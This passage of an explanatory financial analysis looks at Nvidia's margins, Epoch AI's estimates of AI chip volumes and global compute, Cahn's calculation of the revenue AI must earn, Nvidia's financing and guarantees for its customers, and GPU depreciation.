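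A falling margin saves buyers money if the cause is a price cut, but not if the cause is higher costs. The table follows a product that sold for $100 before its margin fell.

| Case | Price | Cost | Nvidia's gross profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the squeeze | $100.00 | $25.00 | $75.00 | 75% |
| Q4 fiscal 2027, same price | $100.00 | $28.50 | $71.50 | 71.5% |
| Fiscal 2028, price up 3.5% | $103.50 | $28.50 | $75.00 | 72.5% |
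| Fiscal 2028, price up 15% | $115.00 | $31.60 | $83.40 | 72.5% |

In the second row, costs have risen 14%, the buyer pays the same as before, and $3.50 that used to go to Nvidia now goes to its suppliers, chiefly the memory makers. The last two rows have the same margin but different profits per product. With a 3.5% price rise, Nvidia passes on the higher cost and earns as much per product as before. With a 15% rise, it earns 11% more per product even though its margin is lower.

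The 15% case comes from Street Signal (2026), a newsletter that relayed a report that AI server prices would rise by more than 15% in many configurations early in 2027. The newsletter concluded that Nvidia would not sacrifice its margin, but Kress announced the lower margin forecast six days later. Nvidia is therefore absorbing part of the increase in memory prices, at least until the new server prices take effect. The table also assumes the product stays the same, but Vera Rubin is replacing Blackwell. Some of the lower margin may come from that change rather than from memory prices.

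### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia does not report how many chips it sells each quarter, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. It starts with compute revenue, which leaves out networking, and removes 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about each product's share of sales. Finally, it divides each model's revenue by its average price to estimate the number of chips sold.

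Epoch AI converts different chip models to H100-equivalents so it can add them up. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured by the peak number of 8-bit operations per second in the chip's specifications. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and a Blackwell GPU in a GB200 or GB300 system is about 2.5.

The October 2025 quarter is a convenient example because nearly all of the sales were Blackwell, two-thirds of them the newer B300. Treating all of them as Blackwell, and using the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges:

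- Hardware revenue: $43.0 billion × 0.97 = $41.7 billion
- GB300: $27.8 billion ÷ $43,000 = 647,000 GPUs
- GB200: $13.9 billion ÷ $37,000 = 376,000 GPUs
- Capacity: 1.02 million GPUs × 2.5 = 2.6 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's price ranges are $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300 and $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200. Depending on the prices, the number of GPUs could be between 900,000 and 1.15 million. Nvidia sells some GPUs on their own and others inside complete servers, so revenue per GPU varies even for the same chip.

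Epoch AI can check its estimates against Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the comparable number is 3 million packages.

| Generation | Epoch AI's estimate | Nvidia's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million |

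The combined estimate is 2% below Nvidia's total. In H100-equivalents it is about 7% below, because the missing chips are the faster ones. The Hopper result is also a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper price estimates partly in response to Huang's disclosure.

One likely cause is that Epoch AI assigned too much revenue to Hopper. Its breakdown gives Hopper about $126 billion, while Huang spoke of $100 billion. Moving $9 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would bring the Hopper count down to 4 million, but it would close only half of the Blackwell gap. Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may therefore also be too high, perhaps because Nvidia sold more of the cheaper versions than Epoch AI assumed. Rounding could explain some of the Hopper difference but not the Blackwell difference, because 2.54 million packages would round to 5 million pieces of silicon.

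### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total, including chips from the other main designers, at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI published the estimate on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power, and the data centers housing them would draw roughly twice that. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

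At Epoch AI's rate of one doubling every seven months, the stock grows 3.3-fold a year. If it was 15 million at the end of 2025, it would have reached about 40 million by the end of October 2026. Nvidia's later sales allow a rough check:

- $271.8 billion of data-center revenue × 0.80 for compute × 0.97 for hardware = $211 billion
- $211 billion ÷ $43,000 = 4.9 million GPUs, or 12.3 million H100-equivalents
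- 12.3 million ÷ 0.60, if Nvidia still supplies 60% of new capacity = 20 million from all makers

The total would then be about 35 million, which implies a doubling time of about eight months. The calculation treats the first Vera Rubin GPUs as Blackwells and leaves out most of January, so the true total is probably somewhat higher.

These totals count every chip sold since the data begin, because Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Chips typically last three to six years, and while sales grow this fast, few are that old. If capacity doubles every seven months, chips more than three years old make up 3% of the total. Owners also have good reason to keep old chips. Nvidia said in November that some customers had renewed multi-year rental contracts for Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney. Retirements would matter much more if growth stopped.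 With flat sales and a four-year life, a quarter of the stock would need replacing each year.

The delay between delivery and use makes a larger difference. Hyperscalers needed about a month to put their Vera Rubin systems to work, compared with about two months for Grace Blackwell, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). If capacity doubles every seven months, a one-month delay leaves about 9% of delivered capacity idle, and a two-month delay leaves 18%. Chips that wait for a building or a power connection can stay idle longer.

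### Why revenue and capacity grow at different rates

Nvidia's data-center revenue rose 68% in fiscal 2026, while the world's computing capacity roughly tripled. Part of the difference arises because revenue covers one year's sales, while capacity includes all the chips sold so far. Nvidia's $193.7 billion in fiscal 2026 was more than its data-center revenue for the previous three years combined. Cumulative revenue from fiscal 2023 onward therefore more than doubled, and capacity would have too if a dollar had always bought the same amount of computing power.

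But a dollar buys more capacity with each generation of chips. At Epoch AI's prices, an H100 cost about $25,600 in 2025. A GB300 cost about $43,000 for 2.5 times the capacity, or $17,200 per H100-equivalent. The same spending bought about 50% more capacity with GB300s than with H100s.

Price rises and sales of other equipment have the opposite effect, because they raise data-center revenue without adding accelerators. Kress expects Nvidia's revenue from central processors to more than double in fiscal 2028.

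H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak speed, but the same chips can do more or less useful work. When SemiAnalysis ran the model DeepSeek R1 on B300 GPUs with different software, output rose from about 1,000 to about 14,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per second per GPU.

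## Judging whether the sales show lasting demand

Nvidia's customers buy chips because they expect to earn money with them, and they will eventually buy fewer if that money doesn't come in. In *AI's $200B Question* (2023), David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, used Nvidia's revenue to calculate how much the companies that sell AI products would have to take in to justify that revenue. He updated the calculation in *AI's $600B Question* (2024).

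### The revenue AI would have to earn

Cahn starts with Nvidia's run rate (one quarter's revenue multiplied by four) or a forecast of it. He doubles it to cover the data center's other costs, such as energy, buildings and backup generators. He then doubles the result so that the company selling to end users, which might be a startup or Starbucks, keeps a 50% gross margin.

| $ billion | 2023 essay | 2024 essay | October 2026 quarter |
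|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's run rate | 50 | 150 | 430 |
| Data-center cost (× 2) | 100 | 300 | 861 |
| Revenue required (× 2) | 200 | 600 | 1,722 |

The 2024 run rate is the forecast that Cahn's $600 billion implies. The last column applies his method to data-center revenue of $107.6 billion.

Cahn compared the required revenue with what AI companies might plausibly earn. In 2023 he assumed that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple would each earn $10 billion a year from AI, and that six others, including Oracle and Tencent, would each earn $5 billion. That left a gap of at least $125 billion. He called these figures "dummy assumptions" and meant them to be generous, since OpenAI was then reportedly earning $1 billion a year. By 2024 OpenAI's revenue had reached $3.4 billion, but the gap had grown to $500 billion.

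Current AI revenue is hard to measure because few large companies report it separately, and adding up the available figures counts some money twice. OpenAI uses its customers' payments to rent computers from Microsoft, which reports the rent as its own revenue. *AI Capex Arms Race*, a blog post on the hyperscalers' 2026 spending plans, puts direct AI revenue at roughly 15% of AI-specific capital spending. If that ratio holds for the $830 billion to $1.1 trillion of spending that buyers' accounts suggest for 2026, AI revenue is about $125 billion to $165 billion, less than a tenth of the $1.7 trillion requirement.

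But AI revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI said its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, about six times the figure in Cahn's second essay. The revenue required by Cahn's calculation has roughly tripled since that essay, so the gap in dollars can widen even if revenue grows faster than spending.

### Testing the multipliers

Cahn's first multiplier now looks too high for a site that uses Nvidia's chips. He defended it in 2024 by noting that Nvidia had used the same ratio in an October 2023 presentation. By August 2026, Nvidia's figures per gigawatt implied a multiplier of about 1.5 for Vera Rubin. Those figures cover construction and equipment, while Cahn also counted energy. Electricity adds little, since running a one-gigawatt site nonstop for five years would use about $3 billion of it at $70 per megawatt-hour, compared with $40 billion for the Nvidia equipment.

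However, Cahn's method also leaves out data centers that use other companies' chips, and this error is larger. With the ranges used earlier for Nvidia's market share and equipment's share of costs, a $430 billion run rate implies total AI capital spending of $770 billion to $1.3 trillion. Cahn's $861 billion is in the lower half of that range. Doubling the range gives a revenue requirement of $1.5 trillion to $2.6 trillion.

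The second multiplier is a judgment about how much profit sellers need. With no margin, they would have to take in $861 billion to cover the cost of the data centers. A 30% margin would raise the requirement to $1.2 trillion, and a 70% margin to $2.9 trillion. Cahn noted in 2023 that he had left out profit for the cloud company in between. If the cloud company also kept 30%, the $1.7 trillion would become $2.5 trillion. A company such as Meta, which uses many of its chips in its own products, needs only one margin. Some of its return comes from better advertising, which may never be counted as AI revenue.

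Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a broader version of that point in reply to Cahn. According to Ben's Bites' *a16z investor*, he argued that AI would become part of every product that contains software, so the world's $5 trillion of IT spending could easily absorb $50 billion of GPUs, which was 1% of the total. Nvidia's current run rate is about 9% of that $5 trillion, and Cahn's revenue requirement is about a third of it. IT spending has grown since, but much of the growth is the AI hardware itself. At today's scale, AI has to bring in new money or replace other large costs, such as wages, because a small addition to existing software budgets can't pay for it.

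### Several years of earnings

Chips earn money for several years, so comparing one year's purchases with one year's revenue seems unfair. Cahn accounts for this in his first essay, where $200 billion is the "lifetime revenue" that a year's worth of GPUs would have to generate. His second essay doesn't repeat the phrase, so readers can easily read its $600 billion as a yearly target.

To turn lifetime revenue into a yearly figure, suppose that every chip earns evenly over five years. Nvidia's data-center revenue from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2027 comes to about $764 billion, including the $393 billion estimate for the current year:

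- $764 billion × 4 = $3.06 trillion of lifetime revenue
- $3.06 trillion ÷ 5 = $611 billion a year

This threshold is much lower than $1.7 trillion. It falls further, to about $450 billion, if chips bought during fiscal 2027 are in use for only half of the year on average. Estimated AI revenue of $125 billion to $165 billion would then be 28% to 37% of what the chips need to earn.

The longer view mostly postpones the problem, however. If Nvidia's sales stayed at today's rate for five years, the yearly requirement would climb back to $1.7 trillion. If data-center revenue instead grows by 75% in fiscal 2028, in line with Nvidia's forecast for the whole company, the requirement would rise from $611 billion to $1.15 trillion, and AI revenue would have to grow by almost 90% in a year to keep pace. Whether the sales show lasting demand therefore depends more on whether AI revenue can keep roughly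 doubling each year than on how large it is now.

All of this concerns the profits of Nvidia's customers, and Nvidia could have sold every chip at full price to buyers who will lose money on them. The calculation also can't show when disappointed buyers would cut back. Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue has more than quadrupled since Cahn warned in 2024 of a bubble "reaching a tipping point".

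Cahn expected overbuilding to hurt investors but make computing cheaper for startups, and he did not conclude that AI would fail. In *AI in 2026*, he predicted a year of delays for data centers and for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), but faster adoption by users. Data-center delays matter to his calculation because Nvidia may already have recorded sales of chips that are not yet earning anything. On the Big Technology Podcast, he also discussed the risk of an "investment-timeline mismatch."

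### When Nvidia helps pay for its own sales

Cahn argued in *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* that the big technology companies were absorbing the risk that demand for AI would fall short. Nvidia now carries some of that risk too, because it invests in customers, promises to rent capacity from them and guarantees some of their obligations. Critics call this circular financing. Unlike Cahn's calculation, their objection is about Nvidia's sales, some of which might not have happened without its support.

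An investment can return to Nvidia as revenue in four steps:

1. Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares in an AI lab.
2. The lab spends the $10 billion on renting computers from a cloud company.
3. The cloud company spends $6 billion of the rent on Nvidia systems.
4. Nvidia records $6 billion of revenue and, at a 75% margin, $4.5 billion of gross profit.

Nvidia has delivered the systems and received the money, so the accounting can be proper. But the $6 billion is not evidence that the lab's own customers will pay for its products. If the lab fails, Nvidia has to write down its shares in the lab while the $6 billion stays in data-center revenue, so anyone using that revenue to gauge demand would not see the correction.

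Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs. Even if all of it came back as orders in fiscal 2027, it would account for only 13% of that year's estimated data-center revenue. The effect on sales could be larger, because a lab with new capital can borrow more and sign bigger contracts.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, wrote on X that true end demand was tiny and that suppliers funded almost all of the customers. Nvidia answered in a memo to analysts that its investments were small relative to its revenue and that the companies it backed earned most of their money from outside customers. Burry's claim is too strong, because hyperscalers still account for more than half of Nvidia's data-center revenue and have large businesses outside AI. But Nvidia's investments have grown a great deal since the memo.

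Nvidia also supports neoclouds by promising to pay for capacity they can't rent out. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed an agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia must buy its unsold computing capacity until April 2032, which would mean renting back chips Nvidia had sold. This makes it safer for CoreWeave to buy chips before it has found customers, and safer for banks to lend to it.

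### The Ohio guarantee

Guarantees are now the largest of these commitments. They could reach $118 billion, including up to $105 billion for OpenAI-related construction, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That construction is an Ohio campus that the developer SB Energy is building, with an initial 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI. An earlier total of $108.5 billion included $3.5 billion for other partners' land, power and buildings. If the Ohio cap hasn't changed, guarantees for those partners have nearly quadrupled to $13 billion.

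The Ohio guarantee covers the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent, as Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. In a typical guarantee like this, the guarantor promises that a building will be worth at least a set amount. If that amount is $6 billion and the owner can get only $4 billion for the building after a tenant leaves, the guarantor pays the $2 billion difference. If the building is worth $7 billion, the guarantor pays nothing.

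In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that Nvidia was weighing a much larger guarantee of $250 billion for a 10-gigawatt campus, plus $350 billion to finance the chips. Together these came to $60 billion per gigawatt, which Huang gave in August as the full cost of a gigawatt. Nvidia then cut the guarantee to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026) in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. The cut looks less like caution when measured per gigawatt, because the July plan guaranteed $25 billion and $105 billion for 4.25 gigawatts comes to about $24.7 billion. Nvidia mainly reduced how much of the campus it covers, and it could extend the guarantee as the campus grows.

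Nvidia responds to the charge of circularity by saying that outside lenders judge each deal, that other customers could use the chips and that its own risk is limited. It had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25, 2026. The guarantees take effect only under set conditions, and the exposure grows as construction proceeds, so $118 billion is the maximum rather than a current debt. Nvidia could afford a large loss, since that maximum equals about one and a half quarters of operating profit at the current rate.

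The argument about outside lenders is the weakest part of this reply. A lender who knows that Nvidia will cover a shortfall has less reason to ask whether OpenAI can fill the building. Nvidia's argument about reusing the chips is stronger, at least if only one customer fails while computing is scarce. In a general slump, the buildings would lose value and the chips would lack new users while Nvidia's sales were falling.

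The deal can still make sense for Nvidia. At $40 billion per gigawatt, equipping 4.25 gigawatts with Vera Rubin systems would bring in up to $170 billion. At the gross margin Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028, about $123 billion of that would be gross profit, more than the $105 billion it could lose on the guarantee. Because a seller with such a high margin can afford to back risky customers, Nvidia's willingness to back them is weak evidence that they will succeed.

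### How much revenue depends on this support

Nvidia estimates that labs it supports financially will account for about a quarter of its business next year. Kress has put the share of data-center revenue from major frontier labs at about 15% for 2026, according to EconoTimes. The two groups of labs may not be identical, but if they largely overlap, Nvidia is becoming more dependent on customers it helps to finance.

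If supported labs stopped buying, the shortage of chips would limit the immediate effect, because other customers would take many of the chips those labs didn't buy. With fiscal 2027 revenue set at 100, customers want chips worth about 200 in fiscal 2028, and Nvidia now expects to deliver 175. If supported labs account for a quarter of the 200 and all of them stopped buying, demand would fall to 150. Nvidia's revenue would then be 14% lower than forecast but still 50% higher than in fiscal 2027. This rough calculation assumes that other customers' orders don't depend on the same labs, but many do, because hyperscalers and neoclouds buy chips to rent to them. In January 2026, Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog of cloud and software contracts.

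Longer payment terms are a simpler form of support, since a supplier that waits longer for its money is lending it to the buyer. Nvidia's unpaid customer bills rose by $22.3 billion in the July 2026 quarter, while its revenue grew by about $14 billion. If customers had been paying within a quarter and had kept to that schedule, unpaid bills should have grown no more than revenue. At least $8 billion of the increase therefore seems to come from slower payment, unless deliveries were unusually late in the quarter. The large buyers that received longer terms may have used their bargaining power, so the increase doesn't prove that anyone is short of cash.

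The US Securities and Exchange Commission has opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, and its focus is not publicly known. According to the same report, Nvidia now assigns sales to countries by the customer's headquarters instead of its billing address, which removed Singapore from the breakdown. That change moves sales between countries without altering the total. An inquiry into the timing of sales or into customer financing would matter more to anyone who uses revenue as a gauge of AI spending.

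### How quickly the chips lose value

In their accounts, companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. A longer expected life lowers the cost recorded each year and raises reported profit.

Suppose a cloud company buys $6 million of servers and earns $1.8 million a year from them after running costs, but newer chips make the servers worthless after three years.

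| $ million | Written off over three years | Written off over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in each of years 1 to 3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Write-off at the end of year 3 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Total | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The company loses $600,000 on either schedule. On the six-year schedule it reports healthy profits until the end, which it may use to justify buying more servers. If the servers instead keep earning $1.8 million a year for all six years, the company makes $4.8 million in total, and the three-year schedule is misleading.

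Burry argued in November 2025 that hyperscalers were depreciating equipment with a two- to three-year product cycle over too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. This would inflate the customers' profits but not Nvidia's revenue, because Nvidia receives the same price whichever schedule the buyer uses. Its future sales would suffer, though, if buyers discovered that they had been losing money.

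Nvidia replied in its memo that customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because that is how long they use them. According to VectorShift's summary of that month's earnings call, Nvidia said all the GPUs in its customers' data centers were fully utilized, including the Ampere generation introduced in 2020. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being worth much. An owner will keep running an old GPU as long as the rent covers electricity and other running costs, even if the owner never recovers the purchase price. Nvidia's customers also disagree about how long servers last. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

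Rental prices are better evidence than utilization because they show what an old chip can still earn. Cahn predicted in 2024 that GPU computing would become a commodity, with new cloud companies driving prices down toward running costs, and that better chips would quickly reduce the value of older ones. So far, though, rental prices for at least some Hopper chips have risen, with Nvidia reporting contract renewals at up to twice the original price. This counts against a useful life of only two or three years, though "up to" describes the best cases, which Nvidia has an interest in reporting.

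Those rents also depend on the shortage. At Epoch AI's prices, peak capacity costs about a third less on a GB300 than on an H100, so customers who could choose either would pay less to rent the older chip, but many can't get new chips. Once supply catches up, rents for Hopper GPUs could fall quickly, and a six-year life that looks cautious in 2026 could prove too long for chips bought now.
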